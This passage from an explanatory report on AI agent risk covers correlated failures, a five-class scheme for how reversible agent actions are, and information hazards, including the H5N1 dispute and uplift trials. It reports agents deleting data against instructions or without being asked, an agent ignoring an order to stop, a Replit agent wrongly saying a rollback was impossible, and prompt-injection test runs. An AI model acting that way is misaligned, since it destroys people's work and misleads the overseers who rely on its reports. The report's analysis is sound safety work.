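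Forlini's interviewees disagree about whether the trouble will last. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, says the person approving a fix sees a recommendation but not the other systems the fix will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says staff don't always have time to test every update fully, but he expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall. He compares the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is better than letting it collapse. If agents also install the fixes, the work will go faster, but testing time will still be short unless somebody deliberately slows the agents down.

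### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent install the same update, and each agent has a 1% chance of doing so in a damaging way. If the agents' errors are independent, about ten companies have an outage, and 100 simultaneous outages are practically impossible. If all the agents run the same model and react identically, there is a 99% chance that no company has an outage and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but when all 1,000 fail together, none can rely on another that is still working. Any cascade would also start from more places. If each failure directly causes an average of 0.5 more ($R = 0.5$), ten initial failures lead to an expected total of 20, and 1,000 lead to 2,000.

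Copies of a model are unlikely to always act alike, because they work from different instructions and their outputs vary somewhat at random. Still, the July 2026 incidents contain some evidence of shared mistakes. Opus 4.7 chose to carry on against a real target in all four of its runs, though four runs are far too few to give a rate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were exchanging messages, so they may have persuaded one another.

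Shared information can also correlate errors. If a hundred agents read the outdated page on Amazon's wiki, many of them might give the same bad advice, even if they ran on different models. Ordinary software can fail in the same way. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed Windows computers that had received it but did not affect Mac and Linux computers, so an organization that used a mixture kept some of its machines. Uniformity does help in a crisis, because a single correction can reach every copy. CrowdStrike needed to withdraw only one file. But a correction can't undo an irreversible action that a copy has already taken.

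### Could a cascade be catastrophic worldwide?

One wrong command or update can spread widely because many people depend on a few suppliers. One faulty file disabled 8 million computers, and one defect cut off hundreds of millions of inboxes. If agents built on a few models come to maintain the software behind banks, hospitals and power grids, an error shared by those agents could reach many of these systems at once.

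Failures can also damage the tools needed for repair. In 2017 AWS could not use its status dashboard, and in 2025 its customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. Power companies need telephone and data networks to restart a grid, and those networks need electricity. If an outage outlasted the batteries and fuel reserves of both, restoring either one could depend on first restoring the other.

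But the accidents described here came nowhere near threatening civilization. The AWS failures centered on one region, and CrowdStrike's affected only Windows. In each case, engineers with working equipment found the cause within hours, and the fault did not destroy the data or machines they needed for recovery. NotPetya did destroy data, but it did not threaten civilization either.

These accidents are a small and unusual sample because they are famous and well documented. In every case except Knight's, the main account comes from the company responsible. No AI agent set off any of the five in the table, so they show how far a mistake can spread but not how often an agent would make one. They also can't rule out a much larger accident, because a system with $R$ close to 1 produces mostly small failures and occasionally an enormous one.

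On this evidence, one wrong command or update could plausibly cost billions of dollars and contribute to deaths. A global catastrophe would probably require more than interrupted services, such as the destruction of equipment that takes years to replace, or a false alarm in a nuclear command system that leaves officials only minutes to decide how to respond.

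## Which actions by AI agents on computers can be undone?

Engineers could repair the computers after the outages at AWS, CrowdStrike and Microsoft because the data had survived and they had the authority to change the machines. Whether someone can undo an AI agent's ordinary actions, such as overwriting a file or sending an email, also depends on these two conditions, and on whether an outsider has already seen the result.

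*Can You Undo It?*, by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi, gives three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must be able to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, a log of who could open a folder last week may meet the first condition, but the agent may still lack the authority to restore those settings, and an outsider may already have seen what the folder contained.

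They use these conditions to sort agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | Name | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0** | No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Reading a file |
| **R1** | Restorable | The actor writes back the recorded state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| **R2** | Compensable | A known second action reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost | Placing an order with a fixed cancellation fee |
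| **R3** | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort | Removing a colleague's access |
| **R4** | Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing private records to a customer |

An action with several effects is classified by its worst effect, and an unclassified action counts as R4. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that agents may take R0 steps alone but should never take an R4 step without authorization.

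The classes are based on what the actor can undo, so R3 includes steps that are reversible in the sense used so far, such as a lockout that an administrator can quickly reverse. The classes also leave out the risk that the tool doesn't work as requested.

### Reading, editing and deleting

Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, but some tools that seem only to read do more. A database query that begins with the usual command for reading can call a function that changes data. Fetching a web page sends a request to somebody else's computer, and the address in that request can carry private data. Waghmare and Sufi examined recorded test runs in which hostile instructions had been planted in the material an agent was reading. They could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. A rule that stopped only actions that change something would have caught 18 of them. Catching the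 other 11 required treating a web request as a way for data to get out.

An edit is easy to reverse if somebody saved the old version, but the reversal can do damage. If an agent wrongly changes a paragraph and a colleague then changes the same file, restoring the saved copy removes the mistake but also erases the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files, and it happened in all eight tests that included a later edit.

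A more careful method compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's changes. It kept the colleague's work in all four tests where the agent and the colleague had edited separate paragraphs. Where both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

A saved copy therefore becomes less useful with time. Suppose colleagues change a shared file twice a day on average, at random times. The chance that nobody has changed it since the agent's edit is 92% after an hour and 14% after a day.

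The same thing happened in a database, where an agent created a table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the new row. Under the reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues, this would be a perfect undo, even though somebody lost their work.

The standard command for undoing a step can remove the wrong one. Programmers use the program Git to record versions of their code, called commits. The documented command for undoing the latest commit worked in ordinary cases. But when a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, it removed the contributor's commit from the current version and left the agent's in place.

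One database tool made each change permanent before it reported back, so the database's own rollback command had no effect, and Waghmare and Sufi classified the tool as R4. But when they had saved the old values beforehand, they could still reverse the change, even after somebody had edited another row. These database and Git experiments covered 16 scenarios with two short texts each, all on local test data. They show that particular ways of undoing a change can fail, but they don't measure how often this happens at work.

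A deletion can be undone only if a copy already exists somewhere the same command can't reach, and an agent may not know whether one does. Waghmare and Sufi entered drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari didn't. All three lost text in an editor with formatting. If the form had saved each change on the computer, the full draft came back in all three browsers.

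### Paying, changing access, sending and publishing

People usually undo a payment by compensation, which depends on the recipient or a bank returning the money. If an agent converts $1,000 to euros by mistake and the bank charges 1% each way, converting it back leaves about $980. This fits R2 because the payer can calculate the loss in advance. A mistaken share purchase fits less well, since nobody knows what the shares will sell for when someone notices the mistake. Cryptocurrency transfers generally involve no bank that could reverse them, so getting the money back depends on the recipient's willingness to return it.

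Changes to access rights are harder to classify. An agent that removes a colleague's access can restore it if it is still an administrator, but an agent that removes its own administrator rights needs somebody else's help. Waghmare and Sufi put changes of this kind in R3. Granting access can be harder to undo than removing it. If an agent makes a private folder public for five minutes, it can make the folder private again, but a stranger who copied the contents still has them. An exposed password is easier to deal with because the owner can replace it, but that doesn't reverse anything a thief has already done with it.

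A message to an outsider breaks the third condition as soon as it arrives. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class intentional delivery to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A later correction helps only if the recipient hasn't yet acted. The Insider's *AI agent deleted the edited season of the Swedish reality show The Challenge* (2026) mentions two cases that Anthropic had disclosed. One of its Claude models sent the police a false tip about a murder, and agents submitted 20 incomplete false visa applications on the US State Department's website. Officials can discard a tip or application once they know it's false, but they can't recover the time they spent on it, and a false tip may already have led them to question somebody.

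Many harmless changes also send messages. For example, moving a meeting in a shared calendar may alert everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such notifications and classify only the change itself, so moving the meeting could count as restorable. They acknowledge that a stricter reviewer who counted every possible notification would put many tools in a higher class.

Unlike the sender of a message, a publisher can't send every recipient a correction, because nobody knows who they all are. A registry can remove a package and a website can take down a page, but removal affects only people who have not yet seen the material. The removal of Mythos 5's package came too late for the systems that had already run it.

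This sorting works best for tools that do one thing. An agent that controls a web browser can read, buy, send or delete with the same kind of click, and an agent that runs code can do all of these in one program. The name of such a tool gives almost no information about whether people can undo the agent's actions.

### Counting tools and counting actions

To see how common irreversible steps are, Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent a set of tools, such as one for reading a calendar and another for adding an entry. Waghmare and Sufi put 21.5% of all the tools in R4, which is 56.7% of the 203 tools outside R0.

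These labels are drafts that the two researchers wrote with the help of AI. To check them, Sufi rated 148 of the tools and agreed with the draft label for 75:

| Class | Tools in the registry | Share of all tools | Labels Sufi agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0** | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
| **R1** | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| **R2** | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
| **R3** | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
| **R4** | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |

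The agreement rate of 51% does not measure how accurate the labels are. Sufi, one of the two authors, approved AI-proposed ratings for 139 of the 148 tools. At least one of those proposals was wrong because it did not account for a search tool's ability to write its results to a file.

Still, when Sufi disagreed with a label, he usually chose a higher class (67 tools) rather than a lower one (six). He accepted only one of the 31 "restorable" labels. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. If his ratings held in the same proportions across the registry, about 31% of the tools would be irreversible instead of 21.5%. The restorable class therefore seems the least reliable, which matters because Waghmare and Sufi would let an agent take R1 steps first and tell people afterwards.

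Developers of MCP tools can also label them as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these labels with their own classes for 481 tools. A simple translation of the labels into the five classes gave a different class for 118 of those tools. Developers had labeled ten of the registry's R4 tools as read-only. The labels cannot express that an action is compensable, so the translation put every R2 tool in a different class.

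Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a far lower figure, based on what agents do. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, meaning single uses of a tool, from customers of Anthropic's programming interface. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Most of the gap between 21.5% and 0.8% probably arises because the first is a share of the tools available to agents and the second is a share of the calls agents made. Suppose an agent has eight tools that read or edit files and two that send messages, so 20% of its tools are irreversible. To fix a program, it reads and edits files 248 times and then sends two messages about the result. Of its 250 actions, 2 are irreversible, or 0.8%. Software engineering, which involves a lot of reading and editing, accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's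 sample. Anthropic notes that long runs of file edits carry more weight in the sample than jobs that an agent finishes in a few steps.

The two studies also define and detect irreversibility differently. Waghmare and Sufi classify a tool by its broadest effect unless a specific rule lowers the class, which tends to raise their figure. Anthropic's classifier processed one call at a time with its context, so it could miss later events in a customer's own systems. It also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the underlying data by hand, but it checked the method on internal data where possible.

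Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, many tasks could contain an irreversible step. If the calls were independent, an agent that made 100 of them would have a 55% chance of taking at least one such step ($1 - 0.992^{100}$). In practice, irreversible steps cluster in certain tasks, so the chance for a typical task is lower. For example, an agent that writes to customers sends many emails, while one that repairs code may send none. Most of these emails are harmless, and the 0.8% doesn't measure how many calls did serious damage.

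Agents are also getting more tools that change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 published MCP tools. Stein distinguishes "action tools", which modify something outside the agent, from tools that read or analyze data. Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, close to the 38% of Waghmare and Sufi's registry that falls outside R0. Their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

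Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, whose effects are the hardest to classify in advance. Stein also counted 1,578 servers with payment tools in February 2026, up from 47 in January 2025. Many were for cryptocurrencies, and Stein notes that financial regulators worry about agents making more transactions with fewer ways to reverse them.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein counted installations, not calls, and assumed that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. A developer who installs a browser tool to try it out counts as much as a company that uses one all day. The category of action tools also groups editing a file with transferring money. The survey shows that agents have more ways to change things, but not whether a larger share of their actions is irreversible.

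The number of irreversible actions could rise even if their share stayed at 0.8%. Stein found that monthly downloads grew from 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026. If use had grown in proportion, that constant share would have meant 175 times as many irreversible actions.

### Deletions and the copies that survived

Deletions are the best-documented way for an agent to destroy something valuable in one step. People recovered their data in some of these cases but not others, depending on where another copy was.

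In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent told him that he couldn't roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it. This is a reason not to rely on an agent's account of what people can undo.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, also got his files back. In November 2026 he asked Claude to correct the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude reported that it had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus, and asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox, an online storage service. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he recovered everything from Dropbox's version history. Such services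 normally copy a deletion to every connected device, so without earlier versions he might have lost the notes.

In September 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted working files that a developer had not backed up, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. He had asked it for a series of repairs to software that analyzed stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last required clearing out an old test folder, which contained 614 Windows "junctions". A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another place on the computer, and these pointed to the developer's working files. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 of those files in 103 seconds.

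Git had been recording versions of the project, but only on the same computer, and the agent destroyed those too. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents. Some Reddit users suggested file-recovery software, but TechRadar does not report whether the developer got anything back. The only source for the account is his Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

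This case also shows that classifying an action by its apparent target can mislead. Deleting temporary copies would have been harmless, and a reviewer who saw only the test folder's name might have approved it. But every working file the agent deleted was outside that folder. At about 470 working files a second, a person who needed ten seconds to react would have lost about 4,700. People sometimes cannot stop a slower deletion either. TechRadar also describes how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tested an agent on a small practice inbox, where it worked as intended. When she gave it access to her real inbox in February 2026, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails even though she told it to stop.

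An agent's deletion may be impossible to undo if the backups are stored with the data. In April 2026, an agent running on Claude deleted the database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent ran into an obstacle and decided, without being asked, to delete a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. Deleting a volume can remove everything on it, including any backups kept there. Tom's Hardware does not report whether PocketOS recovered its data.

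The cause of the largest loss of work is disputed. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had vanished. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

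TV4 first said that it knew nothing about an AI agent, according to The Insider. Its program director then said that no agent had acted independently and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Later that day TV4 announced that its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor", not AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has not published the details. An employee giving an agent too much access might count as a human factor, so the statement doesn't completely rule out an agent's involvement. Because the backup failed, an employee's mistake would have caused the same loss.

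The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again. Several hundred days of labor might produce an equivalent show, but the edit would not be the same and would not be finished in time for the premiere.

These cases can't show how often recovery works. Journalists are more likely to report a dramatic loss than a quickly restored file, and most of the details come from the people affected. But the recoveries and the losses differ consistently in whether a usable earlier version remained. Lemkin and Baude could each return to a version that the agent had not deleted. The command that deleted the developer's files could also delete his only version history, and Mastiff's backup did not work when the company needed it.

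A backup protects data regardless of the agent's intentions or how far ahead it plans. The service that saved Baude's notes would have saved them whether the agent was myopic or far-sighted, as long as the agent could not delete the earlier versions.

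## Why can hazardous information not be taken back after one AI answer?

Baude got his lecture notes back because a copy had survived where Claude could not delete it. A deletion becomes irreversible only when the last copy disappears. Hazardous information is true information that could enable serious harm if it spreads, so a surviving copy is the problem. Its disclosure becomes irreversible as soon as one copy reaches someone who might misuse it.

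Text is easy to copy, so withdrawing it is much harder than recovering it. Suppose 200 copies of a text exist, and a removal campaign has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all 200 is only 13% ($0.99^{200}$). There is an 87% chance that at least one copy survives, which is enough to recover the text.

After a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, its developer can delete the conversation from the company's servers and retrain the model to refuse the next request. Neither step deletes the user's copy or makes the user forget the answer. A correction doesn't help either, because the information is true. People can sometimes make true information useless, for example by fixing the software flaw it describes, but they can't change the biology of a virus. They might develop a vaccine, but that would compensate for the disclosure rather than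 undo it, and it could come too late.

Any misuse may come months or years after the answer, so a model with a short horizon has no reason to withhold the information unless the score for its reply penalizes disclosing it.

### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves out harm from false information, and he doesn't estimate how common these hazards are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

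Several of his types apply to an AI model's answers. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. News that somebody has succeeded also makes it more likely that others will.

An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent idea, even one that is already public. There are many ways to do harm, so a person who intends it has to search for an effective one, and pointing one out shortens the search. A developer who checks only whether each fact in an AI model's answer is public will miss this hazard, even though the model may have picked those facts out of thousands.

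Attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A model that explained at length why it was refusing a question could also draw attention to the information, on a small scale.

### The dispute over bird flu research

The strongest precedent for withholding hazardous information at the last moment concerns H5N1, a bird flu virus. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them (59%) fatal, but the virus did not spread easily between people. Two research teams had produced versions that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University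 of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers in late 2011. The board advises the government on legitimate research that people could misuse. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments.

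Board members defended this advice in an article in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had unanimously judged that the possible harm from full publication exceeded the benefits. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences, and argued that publishing the basic result would warn governments to prepare for a natural pandemic, while leaving out the methods would make it harder for anyone to cause one. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that in 2005 the board quickly supported publishing government scientists' work synthesizing the 1918 flu virus.

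The clearest case for publishing came from a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, whose 22 participants included people directly involved in the research. They thought the details could help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses and might aid vaccine development. Some added that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the journals had removed, because the methods were not new. The participants also saw no practical way to send the details only to people with a legitimate need. They agreed that publishing shortened versions was not viable and preferred full disclosure, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public.

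Scientists also disagreed about how deadly the virus was. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Peter Palese thought the fatality rate was overestimated because it counted only severe cases in hospitals. Osterholm and Kelley replied that the available studies of infection supported a rate between 30% and 80%.

On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers, along with unpublished data on the virus and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both positions. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and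 able to spread through the air. It also feared that withholding useful data would damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling" and unlikely to bring health benefits soon.

The majority changed its advice mainly because it had changed its view of what these two papers would enable. It had not decided that such information should always be public, and it stated that Fouchier's paper should omit details that would enable someone to build a virus with both properties.

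*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. Fouchier needed an export license from the Dutch government, which granted it in April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Science* published his paper in June. Erasmus Medical Center challenged the license requirement in court. As Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) recounts, a district court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier had already applied for and received a license, so the courts never settled whether a government may require one for such a paper.

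The board could recommend withholding the details and later change its mind, but it could not have withheld them once they were published. The delay of about six months made health officials wait for the data, but it gave the board time to learn more. Journalists and scientists had been discussing the general finding since September 2011, so the board could limit only the data hazard.

The board noted that reviewers should identify such problems early in a project, not when a paper is ready to publish. Epstein describes how US policy then moved toward reviewing risky experiments before the government funds them. An AI model's answer allows even less time for review before release than a journal paper does, because the model produces it in seconds. Any decision to withhold the answer therefore has to come from the model or from automatic filters.

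### How much does one answer add?

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task because of an AI's help:

$$U = P(\text{success} \mid \text{answer}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no answer})$$

The second term is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the answer. A person who doesn't get the answer can still use search engines, books and other people. In its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic similarly describes uplift as help with causing serious harm, which people could not have obtained from other sources. How much an answer adds therefore depends on where else the person could find the information.

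| What the answer contains | What the person would otherwise have to do | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Information already public | Find it | Saved time, and a pointer to what matters |
| Public parts that nobody has put together | Find, check and combine the parts | Little for an expert, possibly a lot for others |
| New information | Discover it | Possibly the difference between failure and success |

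The H5N1 papers show how hard it can be to place information in this table. The WHO participants who said experts could fill in the missing details were treating them as something any skilled person could put together. If they were right, publishing the details gave experts little, but withholding them could still have slowed down less skilled people. The members who first voted for withholding thought the details would help others repeat the work.

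An AI developer faces the same difficulty with every answer on a sensitive subject. A model that mostly repeats its training text gives public information, but it can also combine facts that no author has combined before. More capable models may increasingly produce new results.

The counterfactual also includes other AI models. If five companies' models would all give the same dangerous answer, each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds nothing, because the user would ask another. But the five together may add a great deal. Measuring uplift against a world with no AI models avoids this problem, though it overstates what any one company could prevent by acting alone.

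### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests of uplift used to be rare and mostly limited to written exercises. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that in July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers with a trial comparing people who had AI help with people who did not. Anthropic's trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan, so it did not test whether they could carry it out.

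Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the test in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety filters. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

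The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This gives no evidence that AI helped, but it doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

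The researchers therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggested that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

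The participants' experience may explain the small gain. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for routine work, but they often got technical details wrong on a task that required exact ones. Novices may not know enough to notice such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because watching a person's hands teaches some skills better than text does. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them.

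Participants in the AI group wrote an average of 23 prompts a day each, or about 850 over the 37 sessions that a typical participant attended. If 850 replies did not clearly raise the share of novices who finished, a single reply probably adds very little for most of them.

The trial could overstate or understate how well novices would do in real misuse. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, so a novice working alone would probably do worse. But the models date from mid-2025, more than a year ago, and people may have become better at using them since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

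### What Anthropic reports about its 2026 models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whose skill is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

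In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although it found this difficult to establish with full confidence. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was too weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious errors to replace most top experts, but that it could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and materially raise their chance of success.

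The strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 capability came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist scored higher than every team with one. Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

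Anthropic interprets this as a sign that access to the model canceled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but there were only six teams, and if all had been equally good, the top two would both have been non-specialist teams one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the estimate of time saved depends on the graders' judgment. The teams also produced only a written plan, which is much easier than making something work.

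An exercise on chemical weapons compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. The model provided moderate uplift, and the plans were plausible on paper. But reviewers found arithmetic mistakes, and the model presented figures it had invented as confidently as those it had looked up. The plans also left physical problems and scaling up unsolved. Anthropic observed that users with more expertise got more out of the model, which fits the small gain among the novices in the laboratory trial.

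Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's external *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more trials with people, and commission independent risk assessments. These requests seem reasonable because Anthropic both builds the models and judges whether they have crossed its thresholds. Weaker models are less of a concern here, and Anthropic judged the uplift from its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to be limited.

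Anthropic responded to its uncertainty by restricting answers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the same request can come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos version. The H5N1 board wanted a similar arrangement, in which only people with a legitimate need would receive sensitive details, but could not set it up in time. Restricting access is easier for a company that answers each question separately than for a journal that sends every reader the same article. But the company can still misjudge whom it is dealing with, and a vetted person can pass the answer on.

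### Where the AI's part ends

An AI can give a dangerous answer in one competent step, but the person who receives it usually has to do a great deal more before any harm follows. Anthropic focuses its tests on whether models can help people through long, failure-prone tasks, rather than on single replies, because the weapons that could do the most harm require such tasks.

A simple model shows who gains most from an answer. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the person has the right information, the necessary skill and the materials, and that these are independent:

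$$P(\text{success}) = p_{\text{information}} \times p_{\text{skill}} \times p_{\text{materials}}$$

As an invented example, suppose an answer raises the first probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The other two are 0.05 each for a novice and 0.9 each for a well-equipped expert team.

| | Without the answer | With the answer | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points |
| **Expert team** | 32.4% | 64.8% | 32.4 percentage points |

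The answer doubles both chances, but the expert team's chance rises by 324 times as much. Partly for this reason, a ratio such as the trial's 1.4 is little use for judging danger without an estimate of the chance it multiplies. Novices far outnumber expert teams, though, so a tiny increase for each could still add up if many of them meant harm. An AI that tutored somebody for months might also raise the person's skill, but it would do so through hundreds of replies.

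The person still has to act on the information, so others have chances to intervene. A supplier can refuse an order, a colleague can report suspicious work, and the police can make an arrest. Nobody can take back the disclosure, but the harm may still be preventable. But these defenses have to keep working for as long as the information remains useful. Someone who can't get the materials today can keep the answer and try again in five years.

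Some hazardous information can be used with almost no further effort. If a chatbot with access to private records tells a violent man where his former partner now lives, he needs no special skill or materials to act on it. Moving her again would reduce the danger but would not undo the disclosure.

### Publishing a model's weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's involvement. The developer can later take the file off its website, but it can't recover the copies. Publishing weights is therefore as irrevocable as giving a single answer, and it discloses more, because people can then get every answer the model could give.

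Publishing a model also ends the developer's control over its safeguards. When Fable 5's filters flag a request in Anthropic's apps, an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic runs those filters on its own service, so it can tighten or loosen them after launch, and it has already adjusted the cybersecurity filters in Fable 5.1 to block fewer harmless requests. People who run a published model on their own computers don't have to use any filters. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year after publication, the developer can add a warning to the next version but can't withdraw the old one.

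There are still strong reasons to publish models. Independent researchers can examine a published model closely without its developer's permission, and some look for safety problems. Hospitals and companies can run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. A published model keeps working if its developer closes or raises its prices, and it reduces the dependence on a few suppliers that lets one fault spread so widely. Published models let the Toronto team study the threat from worms like theirs, but they are also the reason no AI company could shut such a worm down.

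Supporters also argue that if an equally capable model is already available, publishing another adds little risk. This is a good argument about any one release, but each release also becomes the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise the chance of some misuse by 10% over the previous level, together they multiply it by about 2.6 ($1.1^{10}$), and nobody can go back to an earlier baseline.

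Keeping weights private doesn't fully protect them. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-funded state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Like publication, theft would be irreversible, but a state that stole the weights would have reasons to keep them to itself, whereas publication gives them to everyone at once. A developer that keeps weights private can still publish them later, when researchers know more about the model or defenses have improved, though the delay deprives everyone who could have used the model well.

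The value of that option depends on what the model can do. The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models helped novices only modestly, but no comparable trial of a 2026 model appears to be public. A developer who now published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5 would be taking an irreversible step before knowing the risk, like the company that converts its only database before the test result arrives.

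## Which routes to AI catastrophe need sustained agency, and which need one competent step?

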